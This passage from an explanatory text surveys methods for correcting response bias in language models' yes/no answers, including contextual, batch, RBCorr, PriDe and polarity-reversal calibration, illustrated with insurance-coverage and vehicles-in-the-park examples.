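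The results are discouraging for the word-meaning task, the only one of the three that asks directly about meaning. After calibration, the smaller model was still at chance. The larger model gained about four points, but its calibrated accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across different choices of examples, which is larger than the gain.

Negating the filler question could help to separate bias from the model's reading of the question. A bias towards the word "no" should favour "no" again on "Is N/A not a vehicle?", whereas a model that understands the question should favour "yes". If the plain filler question scores −0.85 and the negated one +0.45, half their sum (−0.20) estimates the bias, and half their difference (−0.65) estimates the reading. This method applies the flip pair from Huang's study to a filler. It works only if the model handles "not" correctly, which many of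 the models in the insurance study apparently failed to do.

### Random words from the same kind of text

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that "N/A" is not neutral even when the task is classifying film reviews. After they used it to calibrate GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the model favoured "positive" slightly more than before. Longer strings of "N/A" increased this shift, while the same number of random English words did not. GPT-J apparently treated "N/A" as mildly negative, so the calibration corrected for a negative bias that the model didn't have.

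Fei and colleagues also found a bias that comes from the vocabulary of a subject, which they call *domain-label bias*. Neither "N/A" nor ordinary English words can reveal it. GPT-J had no preference when it had to label random English words as "neutral" or "hate". When the words came from a set of tweets collected to study hate speech, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, even though the words were in random order and the set contained nearly as many neutral tweets as hateful ones.

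Their correction, *domain-context calibration*, uses such words as the filler. They pool the words of all the unlabelled texts and draw as many at random as an average text contains. They do this 20 times, average the resulting probabilities and divide by them as before:

c(y) = (1/20) × Σ p(y | random text j), for j from 1 to 20

Drawing from only 50 texts was enough for a good estimate. The random filler text had to be long for long texts and short for short ones.

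The next table gives their average macro-F1 on three sets of tweets, in which the model had to detect hate, irony and offensive language. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes a model for neglecting any of the answers.

| Model and prompt | Uncalibrated | Standard filler | Random words from the tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
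| GPT-J, 8 examples | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, 8 examples | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002, 8 examples and instructions | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

When the prompt had no examples, the standard filler did much worse than no correction, and the random words did clearly better. Later tests again found a smaller benefit. Reif and Schwartz saw substantial gains when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly none for instruction-tuned models given eight or more. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, correcting with random words lowered the smaller PaLM 2's score on matching sentences to questions from 81.2 to 65.6 percent, a large loss but smaller than the one "N/A" caused.

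For questions about meaning, calibrating with random words also removes whatever leaning the subject matter produces, even if that leaning is correct. Suppose a user asks whether each of twenty kinds of lorry is a vehicle. Random words from that list are all about lorries, and the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.95 for them. That becomes the new threshold, so a milk float at 0.93 would be classed as not a vehicle. The tweets did not have this problem because about half of them really were neutral. Someone with twenty disputed cases and no answer key can't know whether a leaning towards "yes" comes from the vocabulary or from the cases.

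### Dividing by the answer's probability without the premise

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) starts from a different problem, that different wordings of the same idea compete for probability, which puts rare wordings at a disadvantage. For example, when asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give "puddle" a higher probability than "whirlpool bath" because "whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and most of the probability for that idea goes to "bathtub", which isn't among the options.

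Their remedy is to measure how much more probable the question makes an answer than it would be anyway:

corrected value of y = p(y | full prompt) / p(y | short cue)

The short cue is usually the end of the prompt, such as "because" or "the answer is:". Holtzman and colleagues call the logarithm of this ratio *domain conditional pointwise mutual information*. The method gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 62.5 to 87 percent of their test sets, depending on the size of the model. The test sets were mostly multiple-choice questions with longer answers.

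Competition between different wordings of the same answer is much less of a problem in yes/no questions, because adding the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "YES" removes most of it. The remaining bias is the model's preference for one answer word after the cue. If the cue is the same for every case, the formula is contextual calibration with the cue as the content-free input, and again changes only the threshold between yes and no.

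Calibration with content-free inputs achieved little on yes/no questions about a passage. A model could score 62.2 percent on these questions without reading anything, by always giving the more common answer.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Answer preferred after the cue alone | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | the more common one | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| 6.7 billion | the less common one | 61.0% | 61.0% |
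| 13 billion | the more common one | 61.1% | 60.3% |
| 175 billion | the less common one | 62.5% | 64.0% |

Dividing by the cue's probabilities penalizes whichever answer the cue favours. Accuracy fell in the two models where this pushed answers away from the more common right answer, and stayed the same or rose slightly in the other two. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but some of a correction's measured gain or loss may come from the mix of right answers in the test set. A correction that lowered accuracy here could have raised it on a test set with a different mix.

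### Corrections that differ from case to case

All these methods move a single threshold as long as the filler is the same for every case. If the filler contains part of the case, each case gets its own threshold, and the correction can change the ranking of the cases as well as their verdicts.

*Task Calibration* (2024) uses partial inputs to correct bias in tasks where the model decides whether one text follows from another. For each pair, it queries the model with both texts, with only the first, and with only the second. It then factors the two partial results out of the combined one to remove answers that the model based on only one of the texts.

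In the park example, the equivalent would be to ask about each object with and without the ordinance. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.42 for the skateboard with the ordinance and 0.50 without it, and 0.24 for the pram with the ordinance and 0.15 without it. Dividing each object's "yes" and "no" probabilities by their baselines, then rescaling them to sum to 1, leaves the skateboard at 0.42 but raises the pram to 0.64. The pram now counts as a vehicle and the skateboard doesn't. Shifting the threshold couldn't produce this result, because it would leave the skateboard ranked above the pram.

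Whether this correction is an improvement depends on the question. The corrected value measures how much the ordinance changed the model's answer. That could be useful if the ordinance defines "vehicle" unusually and the user wants to know whether the model applied the definition. But if the user is asking what "vehicle" ordinarily means, the answer without the ordinance is close to what they asked for. In the trampoline dispute, this kind of correction would divide out the model's general understanding of "landscaping", which is what Judge Newsom wanted to find out.

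## Calibration on a set of real questions

Fillers give a poor estimate of response bias when they mean something to the model, and a meaningless filler is hard to find. Zhou and colleagues' *Batch Calibration* proposes a method of the same name that uses no filler. The user asks the model a batch of real questions, without needing to know the right answers, and treats its average leaning toward yes or no across the batch as response bias.

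Zhou and colleagues had seen "N/A" fail on tasks that compare two texts, and they also distrusted random words. They suspect that a model may find accidental connections between a filler such as "that What old rubisco's the did Which?" and the solved examples in the prompt. Real questions are at least the kind of input that the correction will later apply to.

### Average, subtract, decide

The method has three steps.

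1. Ask every question in the batch in the same question form, and read p(yes) and p(no) for each.
2. Take the logarithm of each probability, and average the logarithms for "yes" and for "no" separately.
3. On each question, subtract each answer's average from its own logarithm, and choose the answer with the larger result.

For a batch of M questions, this gives

corrected value of y on question i = ln p(y | question i) − (1/M) × Σ ln p(y | question j), for j from 1 to M

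With two answers, the difference between the two averages is the average answer score, so the formula reduces to

corrected answer score = answer score − average answer score of the batch

Like calibration with a filler, this method shifts the threshold, but the new threshold is the average score on real questions. The table shows this shift for the six park cases from the last section, whose scores average −0.38.

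| Case | p(yes) | Answer score | Corrected score | Vehicle before | Vehicle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.95 | +2.94 | +3.32 | yes | yes |
| Mobility scooter | 0.61 | +0.45 | +0.83 | yes | yes |
| Skateboard | 0.42 | −0.32 | +0.06 | no | yes |
| Roller skates | 0.33 | −0.71 | −0.33 | no | no |
| Pram | 0.24 | −1.15 | −0.77 | no | no |
| Picnic table | 0.03 | −3.48 | −3.10 | no | no |

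The skateboard's score of 0.42 is only just high enough to change its answer to "yes". If the user had averaged the probabilities instead of their logarithms, the threshold would have been 0.43 and the answer would have stayed "no". Users should therefore decide how to average before they see any verdicts.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a running version, which updates the average as new questions arrive. This avoids waiting for a full batch, but the correction for the earliest questions is based on very few cases. In their experiments, they computed the average once, after the model had answered the whole test set.

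### Consistent wording, changeable verdicts

Batch calibration has an advantage over fillers when the same batch goes through two opposite question forms. Let t be how strongly the model favours "covered" in a particular case, and let b and b′ be the response biases of the plain and the negated form. If each bias is the same for every case, the scores are

plain: t + b

negated: −t + b′

If T is the average of t over the batch, the average scores are T + b for the plain form and −T + b′ for the negated form. Subtracting each average from the scores for its form leaves t − T and −(t − T). This removes both biases, whatever their size, and the two verdicts always agree. Calibrating with a filler removed the trampoline model's contradiction only if the filler's score fell between −0.32 and −0.20.

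However, the correction also removes T, which is the model's overall assessment of how often the cases in the batch are covered, not a bias. Suppose the trampoline scores of −0.32 and −0.20 combine a bias of −0.26 on both forms with a t of −0.06. In a batch where T is +0.16, the corrected scores are −0.22 and +0.22, and both mean that John is not covered. In a batch where T is −0.20, they are +0.14 and −0.14, and both mean that he is. The two wordings now give the same verdict, but that verdict depends on which other cases the user put in the batch.

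The same thing can happen with the park ordinance. If the user replaces the picnic table with a lorry at 0.97, the average score rises from −0.38 to +0.78, and the corrected answer to whether the mobility scooter is a vehicle changes from yes to no, although nothing about the scooter or the ordinance has changed. Someone who wanted that result could choose the batch to get it, so a careful user would fix the batch in advance and publish it with the verdict.

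The size of the batch matters too. Zhou and colleagues found that about 10 unlabelled questions were enough for strong accuracy on their tests. That is a statement about averages over hundreds or thousands of questions. An average taken from a random sample of n questions has a standard error of about

standard deviation of the scores / √n

The six park scores have a standard deviation of 2.1, which gives an error of about 0.66 with 10 questions and 0.21 with 100. The skateboard exceeded the threshold by 0.06, which is smaller than either error. Ten questions may be far too few to decide a close case, even if they are plenty for raising a benchmark score.

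### Gains and failures of batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues tested batch calibration on 13 language tasks with Google's PaLM 2, using one solved example for each possible answer. Average accuracy rose from 66.2 to 74.4 percent for the smaller model and from 75.2 to 81.1 percent for the larger one. With contextual calibration, the averages were 62.4 and 77.8 percent. On matching sentences to questions, where "N/A" had lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 24 points, batch calibration raised it by one point and raised the larger model's from 64.7 to 87.9 percent.

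The gains were smaller on yes/no questions about a passage. The smaller model improved from 84.0 to 87.8 percent, while the larger one stayed at about 90. The larger model lost about three points on each of the two tasks that ask whether one sentence paraphrases another. On a test of whether one text implies another, batch calibration helped across ten prompt templates, but a good template improved the results further.

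People who ask a chatbot about a disputed word rarely supply solved examples, and the evidence that calibration helps without them is weaker. In a single run without examples, the smaller PaLM 2's average accuracy rose only from 63.0 to 64.1 percent with calibration, and its accuracy on yes/no questions about a passage fell from 86.5 to 84.0 percent.

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, report a case where batch calibration failed. They asked two open models whether short extracts from computer logs showed an anomaly, using four sets of logs and three kinds of prompt. Half of the extracts showed one. They counted a combination of model, log set and prompt as degenerate if the model answered "anomaly" more than 85 percent or less than 15 percent of the time. Of the 24 combinations, 11 were degenerate before correction and 12 after batch calibration.

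Subtracting the average score balances the answers only when about half the scores lie on each side of the average. Suppose a model scores nine cases at +0.5 and one at −9.5. The average is −0.5, so the corrected scores are +1.0 and −9.0. The nine "yes" answers don't change, because the one very confident "no" pulled the average below the other scores. Patel and colleagues don't explain their result, but skewed scores like these could produce it. Subtracting the median would guarantee an even split, which is desirable only if the right answers are evenly split.

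### A fixed set with equal numbers of each answer

A batch that changes with every user is awkward for anyone who wants reproducible verdicts. In *RBCorr*, Om Bhatt and Anna Ivanova use a fixed one. They set aside some questions with known answers, half "yes" and half "no", and average the log-probability of each answer over that set. They then subtract these averages on every other question. For a yes/no question, the threshold becomes

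threshold = ½ × (average score on the "yes" questions + average score on the "no" questions)

Bhatt and Ivanova tried sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, drawing 100 random sets of each size. They found that the gains grew only slightly with set size, and they chose sets of 100 questions as generally stable.

They report bias separately from accuracy, using the *total variation distance* between the right answers and the model's answers:

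distance = ½ × Σ |G(x) − M(x)|

G(x) is the share of questions whose right answer is x, M(x) is the share on which the model answers x, and the sum runs over all possible answers. A distance of zero means the two shares are equal for every answer. If half the right answers are "yes" and the model says "yes" 30 percent of the time, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.2. On a balanced yes/no test, the distance is the gap between the model's share of "yes" and one half, so it can't exceed 0.5. The distance doesn't measure accuracy, since random guessing on a balanced test would also give a distance close to zero.

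Two of the ten test sets are fairly close to questions about meaning. COMPS has questions about whether things have certain properties, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and the same question about a trolley. EWoK has questions about everyday situations, such as whether Chao is helping Yan if Chao is making Yan's job easier. Unlike disputed questions about meaning, these have agreed answers. The table compares three corrections on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, given an instruction and two solved examples. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

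| Test and version | Accuracy before | Distance before | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr | Distance after RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS, base | 79.0% | 0.185 | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 | 0.011 |
| COMPS, instruction-tuned | 86.3% | 0.036 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.011 |
| EWoK, base | 65.9% | 0.305 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 | 0.018 |
| EWoK, instruction-tuned | 75.0% | 0.122 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 | 0.018 |

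On COMPS, the base model slightly outperformed the tuned one after correction, so its lower initial score seems to have been mostly due to response bias. The tuned model, the kind used in chatbots, gained almost nothing from any of the methods.

On EWoK, RBCorr reduced the tuned model's distance from 0.122 to 0.018, so the share of "yes" answers must have moved by at least 10 points, and at least one answer in ten changed. Yet accuracy rose by only half a point, so nearly as many answers must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Bhatt and Ivanova argue that the correction is still worth making when testing models, because it rules out bias as the reason for a poor score. But it does little for someone who wants one verdict, because a changed answer was hardly more likely than the original to be right.

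RBCorr and batch calibration also did little harm when there was little bias to remove. On multiple-choice questions with four options, neither changed the accuracy of either model by more than 0.7 points. Contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points. In one subject group, social science, the base model was almost unbiased before calibration, with a distance of 0.038, and the fillers raised the distance to 0.386.

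In all ten test sets, half the right answers were yes and half were no. That leaves open whether a balanced calibration set does better than an ordinary batch when one answer is right more often than the other, which is where it ought to help most.

### Corrections rarely carry over

Collecting a hundred calibration questions would be less of a burden if the resulting correction also worked under other conditions. Bhatt and Ivanova tested this by estimating a correction under one set of conditions and applying it after changing only the model, the test set or the prompt. They used 500 calibration questions for these runs. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction that a correction estimated under the new conditions would have achieved.

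| What changed | Transfers tried | Successful | Average change in accuracy, all transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 912 | 22% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt | 624 | 10% | 0.0 points |

The standard for success is strict, and where the original correction gains only half a point, chance alone could make a transfer fail. Even on average, though, corrections taken from another model or prompt did not improve accuracy and slightly increased the bias. Transfers between models stayed within one family, such as Llama, so the differences between models were not extreme. In the cases that Bhatt and Ivanova examined individually, a correction could transfer in one direction but not in the other.

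Their prompts differed in whether they included an instruction and examples, not in polarity or in the order of the answers. A correction might transfer more easily across those differences, but there is little reason to count on it. Reversing the printed order can turn a bias towards "no" into a bias towards "yes", and a correction estimated for the original order would then increase the bias. Estimating the bias separately for every question form is safer. With 100 questions for each of the nine forms in the insurance study, this takes 900 queries per model, and all of them may need repeating when the provider updates the model.

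The correction also depends on the questions used to estimate it. A correction estimated on general-knowledge questions will probably not suit insurance disputes, and one estimated on insurance disputes may not suit questions about vehicles in parks.

### When the right answers are not evenly split

Batch calibration tends to push the answers towards an even split. In the insurance survey, though, most respondents favoured coverage in 84 of the 138 scenarios. A correction that produced 69 verdicts of "covered" and 69 of "not covered" would contradict the majority in at least 15 of them. Even with a perfect ranking of the scenarios, it could agree with the majority on no more than 123, or 89 percent.

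The total variation distance gives the same number. The distance between the survey's split and an even one is 84/138 − 0.5, or 0.109, and multiplying it by the 138 questions gives 15. For any set of yes/no questions, this product is the smallest possible number of disagreements.

Whether an even split is an improvement depends on the model's original total. On the plain form, the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama gave 59 verdicts of "covered", so an even split, with 69, would bring its total closer to the survey's. GPT-4 gave 77, so an even split would move its total further from the survey's.

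Purushothama and colleagues fitted a line to GPT-4's probabilities and the respondents' answers to find the threshold that best matched the survey. It was −0.25, so GPT-4's answer would count as "covered" even when "not covered" was up to 0.25 more probable. With that threshold, GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 83 percent of the scenarios, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered". The 83 percent is somewhat inflated because the threshold came from the same scenarios. Still, matching the survey requires a threshold below zero, while splitting GPT-4's answers evenly requires one above zero, so a user who balanced the answers would be moving the threshold in the wrong direction.

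*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* also assumes that each answer is correct equally often, and describes this assumption as the main limitation of its method. It adds that earlier methods made the same assumption, and that a handful of examples is too few to estimate the true proportions.

Zhou and colleagues offer a partial remedy for users who have labelled questions. They multiply the batch average by a strength γ before subtracting it. A γ of 0 leaves the answers unchanged, and a γ of 1 is ordinary batch calibration. Fitting γ on 128 labelled questions per answer raised average accuracy from 74.3 to 75.3 percent. Accuracy rose by almost six points on one of the paraphrase tasks but fell slightly on five of the 13 tasks. In the six park cases, a γ of 0.5 would put the threshold at −0.19, and the skateboard would not count as a vehicle. Without labelled questions, a user has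 no principled way to choose between 0.5 and 1.

Users usually can't guess the right share either. Disputes over a policy's wording reach a court because both sides thought they had a case, and nothing guarantees that the right answer is yes in half of them. A survey could supply the share, but only for cases like the ones it covered.

### Calibrating on clear cases

A balanced calibration set doesn't force an even split on the disputed questions, because the threshold is set using separate questions. If the threshold comes from a hundred other questions, the model can still classify all twenty disputed objects as vehicles. RBCorr takes its balanced set from tests with an answer key. No key exists for the disputed cases of a word such as "landscaping", but the calibration set can use cases that hardly anyone would dispute.

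For John's policy, the clear members could include planting a hedge and laying a lawn, and the clear non-members could include rewiring a kitchen and repairing a car. Each question would need the same kind of detail as the trampoline query, with the same policy, an injury, a lawsuit and a claim of about the same length, because a correction estimated on short, bare questions may not apply to long ones. The framing, printed answers and cue would also stay the same, and the user would repeat the whole set in every question form.

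A writer's own sense of which cases are clear is unreliable. Many respondents did not see the "plainly not covered" insurance scenarios that way, and Waldon and colleagues found large differences in agreement between scenarios that they could not explain. It is better to have a group of people sort the cases. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, does this for insurance claims, using crowdsourced responses to label each claim as clearly covered, clearly not covered or unclear. The 138 scenarios include 46 written to be clearly covered and 46 written to be clearly not covered, so if most of these passed this check, they could provide close to the 100 questions that RBCorr uses.

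The solved examples in a prompt can also serve as calibration cases. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, object that fillers are not neutral and that users don't have a whole test set to average over. They remove one example from the prompt, ask the model about it with the others still in place, and then ask again with its words in random order. They do this for every example, average the resulting probabilities, and divide the model's later probabilities by that average. With eight examples, this raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 on 27 datasets from 48 to 60. They compared the method with filler methods but not with batch calibration, and their models are now old. With the car, the bus, the picnic table and the kite as examples, the estimate would rest on only four cases.

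A threshold set from clear cases depends on how far those cases are from the category boundary, and adding more of them does not fix this. If the clear landscaping jobs score +2.6 on average and the clear non-members −3.4, the threshold is halfway between, at −0.4, and the trampoline, at −0.32, counts as landscaping. If the user instead picks non-members closer to the category, such as repairing a garden shed rather than a car, and they average −2.2, the threshold rises to +0.2 and the trampoline no longer counts. The threshold moved because the non-members changed, even though the model's response bias is the same in both calculations.

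Checking the threshold against the clear cases doesn't show exactly where to put it. If every clear member scores above +1.5 and every clear non-member below −1.5, any threshold between those values sorts all of them correctly. The disputed cases probably score in the same range, so their verdicts depend on where in that range the threshold falls. Users can at least choose non-members that are about as far outside the category as the members are inside it, judging distance by how strongly people agree about each case. They can also choose several sets of clear cases in advance and report the verdicts that result from each set.

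The response bias may also differ between clear and disputed cases. Huang's constant shift predicted individual dilemmas poorly, and nobody seems to have compared the bias in clear and disputed cases of a word. Flip pairs allow a rough check without an answer key, since half the sum of a case's plain and negated scores estimates its bias. If the average bias is −0.10 for the clear cases and −0.50 for the disputed ones, a correction based on the clear cases will remove only about a fifth of the bias in the disputed ones.

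## Averaging over answer orders and reversed questions

A threshold estimated on clear cases can miss the bias on the disputed case. A user can measure that bias directly by asking about the disputed case in several question forms, chosen so that each bias favours "covered" in some forms and "not covered" in others. Combining the scores correctly then cancels the bias.

### The answer score as a sum

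To see which biases cancel, it helps to write the answer score as a sum:

answer score = ± t + w ± p + e

Here t, the model's reading of the case, is how strongly it favours "covered" apart from any response bias. It counts as +t when the question asks whether John is covered and as −t when it asks whether he is not covered. The answer-word pull w is positive if it favours "yes". The position pull p is positive if it favours the answer printed first, so it counts as +p when "yes" comes first and −p when "no" does. The remainder e is any effect specific to this case in this question form.

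Suppose the reading is +0.4, the answer-word pull −0.9 and the position pull +0.3, with no remainder.

| Question | Sum | Answer score | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | +0.4 − 0.9 + 0.3 | −0.2 | no | not covered |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | +0.4 − 0.9 − 0.3 | −0.8 | no | not covered |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | −0.4 − 0.9 + 0.3 | −1.0 | no | covered |
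| Is John not covered, no or yes? | −0.4 − 0.9 − 0.3 | −1.6 | no | covered |

The model answers "no" every time. Someone who asked only the two direct questions would get the same answer in both orders and might trust it, although the model's interpretation of the case favours coverage.

### What each average cancels

*Order averaging* means asking a question once with each printed order and averaging the scores. For the direct question, the scores of −0.2 and −0.8 average to −0.5. The position pull cancels because it raised one score by 0.3 and lowered the other by 0.3. But both scores contain the whole answer-word pull, so the answer is still "no".

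*Polarity reversal* deals with the answer-word pull. The two reversed questions average −1.3. The reading counts in opposite directions in the two averages, while the pull towards "no" counts the same way in both, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the reading:

reading = ½ × (direct average − reversed average) = ½ × (−0.5 + 1.3) = +0.4

Half the sum of the two averages gives the answer-word pull, −0.9. The subtraction also removes verdict attachment, the tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. Balancing the orders and labels does not remove this tendency.

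In this example, two calls would have been enough. With "yes or no" printed both times, half the difference between −0.2 and −1.0 is +0.4, because the position pull is the same in both scores and also cancels. The other two calls correct for a position pull that differs between the direct and reversed questions. If the pull were +0.3 on the direct question but −0.1 on the reversed one, the reversed score of −1.0 would become −1.4, and the two-call estimate would be +0.6, while all four calls would still give +0.4.

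Averaging reduces the remainder but doesn't cancel it. If the four remainders were independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.3. A true reading of +0.4 would then appear negative about 9 percent of the time. More wordings of each polarity would lower that risk. Huang used twelve pairs of opposite wordings for each moral dilemma.

Repeating a question in the same form helps much less than varying the form. When Huang had models rate courses of action on numerical scales, differences between the forms accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in a typical configuration, and chance differences between repeats for the rest.

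Huang also compared the stance recovered from balanced yes/no questions with decisions that the same models wrote in their own words. Across 21 configurations, the median correlation over the dilemmas was 0.87. This is good evidence that the averages rank cases sensibly, but not that zero is the right threshold, since adding the same leftover bias to every case would leave the correlation unchanged.

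### Rules for combining the forms

Before combining the forms, the user changes the sign of the scores on the reversed questions, so that a positive score always favours "covered". The four scores in the example become −0.2, −0.8, +1.0 and +1.6. The table shows four ways to combine the scores into one verdict, applied to this example and to a second one in which three scores are +0.8 and the fourth is −4.0.

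| Rule | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | +0.4, covered | −0.4, not covered |
| Mean probability of "covered" | 0.58, covered | 0.52, covered |
| Majority vote | 2 to 2, no verdict | 3 to 1, covered |
| Accept only if all forms agree | no verdict | no verdict |

With two forms, the mean score and the mean probability always give the same verdict. They also agree on any number of forms if the pulls cancel in pairs and there is no remainder. They differ in the second example because a score has no limit, while a probability can't fall below zero. A very high-confidence answer to one form can therefore outweigh low-confidence answers to three others in the mean score, but not in the mean probability. If the user suspects that the model has misinterpreted one of the forms, the mean probability is safer.

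The mean probability can misrepresent how strongly the model favours a verdict. With no position pull and an answer-word pull of −3 instead of −0.9, the direct question would give "covered" a probability of 0.07 and the reversed one 0.97. Their mean is 0.52, which looks like near-indifference, but the mean score is still +0.4, equivalent to a probability of 0.60.

A majority vote needs only the answers, but it discards their probabilities, which matter most in close cases. In the first example, the pull towards "no" makes the vote split by polarity and end in a tie, and the same would happen for any reading between −0.6 and +0.6. An odd number of forms would avoid the tie only by giving one polarity an extra vote, and the pull would then decide the verdict.

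The strictest rule is to require all four forms to agree. Under the additive model without a remainder, they agree only if the reading is larger in size than the two pulls combined, which here means beyond ±1.2. A strongly biased model will therefore return few verdicts, mostly on clear cases. However, the user learns when a verdict depends on the wording, which the user cannot see from an average.

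All four rules use the same calls. For the 138 insurance scenarios, four forms take 552 calls instead of 138, and crossing polarity, order and a pair of neutral labels takes 1,104. Someone with a single dispute needs only four or eight calls, so the extra calls are hardly a reason to ask only once. The agreement rule can take fewer calls, because the user can stop at the first conflict. It makes sense to ask the reversed question second, since in the example the two direct questions agree and the conflict appears only when the polarity changes.

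### Why the set of prompts has to be balanced

Research outside law also supports the advice to combine several prompts. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) ran five experiments on similarity judgments with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They tested combinations of option order, option labels, question framing and whether the model had to justify its answer. In one task, they gave a model three sets of five countries and asked whether the second or third set was more like the first.

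Columbia Business School's press release *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) reports that the models chose the option listed first in 63 percent of 5,447 prompts. They chose the option labelled B over the one labelled C 74 percent of the time. In a simpler version with 64,800 trials, they chose the first option 64.29 percent of the time. When the researchers aggregated the answers over randomized prompts, that figure fell to 50.01 percent for ChatGPT and 50.06 percent for Llama. The researchers recommend aggregating as standard practice.

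A figure so close to 50 percent is little evidence that the aggregated judgments are good, because a preference for the first position has to cancel in the total if each option comes first equally often. The more useful result for meaning questions is that framing and justification changed the strength of the order and label biases. A bias measured under one framing may therefore be stronger or weaker under another, which is a reason to test every combination of these features instead of correcting for them one at a time.

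Brucks and Toubia told the models that the order and labels were random, but neither bias went away. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, similarly asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to consider shuffled options "fairly and without bias", but its preference for particular letters was no weaker.

Averaging many prompts does not remove a bias they all share. Two thousand paraphrases that all ask whether John *is* covered would leave the whole answer-word pull in the average. A partly balanced set leaves part of it. With three direct questions and one reversed question, half of the pull remains, which changes the example's reading from +0.4 to −0.05, and the user would report "not covered".

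An average should also come with the individual scores. A result of +0.4 from forms that all score between +0.3 and +0.5 is much better evidence than the same result from forms that range from −0.8 to +1.6. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh examine a wider range of choices for models that stand in for survey respondents. They list the defensible prompts, run them across six models and measure how much each choice, such as framing or temperature, contributes to the variation in answers. For a disputed word, the equivalent would be to publish the verdict from every form in a list fixed beforehand.

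### PriDe, a cheaper way to estimate the bias

Averaging over every arrangement of the answers takes a lot of computation when there are many questions with several options. Zheng and colleagues proposed *PriDe* (short for "debiasing with prior estimation") to reduce that computation. It runs the full set of arrangements on a small sample of questions, estimates the model's preference for each label from them, and removes that preference from the answers to the other questions.

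With two lettered options, the method works as follows.

1. For a few questions, ask once with "covered" as option A and once with "covered" as option B.
2. For each of these questions, average the log-probability of each letter over the two versions, then convert the averages into probabilities that add up to one. This is the question's *prior*, the model's preference between the letters.
3. Average the priors over the sample.
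4. Ask every other question once, and divide each letter's probability by its average prior.

Suppose that in one scenario, the log-odds of A over B are +0.9 when A means "covered" and +0.1 when A means "not covered". Half their sum is +0.5, which corresponds to a prior probability of 0.62 for A. Half their difference is +0.4, which is the model's log-odds for "covered" after removing that prior.

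If the average prior over the sample is also 0.62, the user can correct a new scenario from a single call. Suppose the model gives A, meaning "covered", a probability of 0.55. Dividing each answer's probability by its prior gives 0.55 / 0.62 = 0.89 for A and 0.45 / 0.38 = 1.18 for B, so the verdict changes to "not covered".

For questions that the user asks only once, PriDe also shifts the threshold. Its advantage over batch calibration is that it does not push the verdicts towards an even split, because swapping the options cancels the model's reading of each case before the user averages over cases. A sample in which nearly everyone is covered can therefore give the same threshold as one in which hardly anyone is. PriDe also needs no answer key or meaningless filler.

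The next table gives average results for 20 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four lettered options. Zheng and colleagues measured bias by how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For each letter, they calculated the share of questions the model got right when that letter was correct, then took the standard deviation of these shares. Changes are in percentage points.

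| Method | Calls per question | Change in unevenness | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the letters | 1 | −5.1 | −2.9 |
| PriDe, sample of 5% | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| PriDe, sample of 40% | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| Four arrangements of every question | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |

PriDe with a 5 percent sample achieved about two thirds of full averaging's reduction in bias but less than a quarter of its gain in accuracy. This suggests that much of the benefit of full averaging comes from smoothing out the remainders, which a single threshold can't do. The changes to individual answers suggest the same. On a general-knowledge test, PriDe changed 12 percent of the 30-billion-parameter Llama's answers and full averaging changed 25 percent. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, while full averaging also changed confident ones.

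These figures come from 2023 models, some of which did no better than guessing before correction. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most accurate of them on ARC-Challenge, improved only from 84.3 to 85.0 percent with full averaging, and scored 84.2 percent with PriDe using the 5 percent sample.

The estimated preference carried over reasonably well from one subject to another, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. Bhatt and Ivanova had much less success transferring their corrections between test sets, but they set a stricter standard. Adding examples to the prompt can reverse the preference. The 30-billion-parameter Llama tended to avoid the letter C without examples but favoured it with five. The user should therefore estimate the preference again whenever the examples change.

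PriDe saves fewer calls on yes/no disputes than on questions with four options. Asking about each of the 138 insurance scenarios with both arrangements of the letters takes 276 calls, while PriDe with a sample of seven scenarios takes 145. For a handful of disputed cases, one more call per case gives each its own correction, so there is little reason to accept a constant threshold.

### When the model misreads the reversed question

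Swapping the printed order of the answers doesn't change the question's meaning, so the model has nothing new to misunderstand. Polarity reversal adds a "not" or a "disagree", and the subtraction works only if the model takes that word into account. The table shows what happens to the earlier example if it doesn't. The direct average is −0.5 in every case.

| How the model treats "not covered" | Reversed average | Estimated reading |
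|---|---|---|
| Understands it | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Its reading of the case has no effect on the answer | −0.9 | +0.2 |
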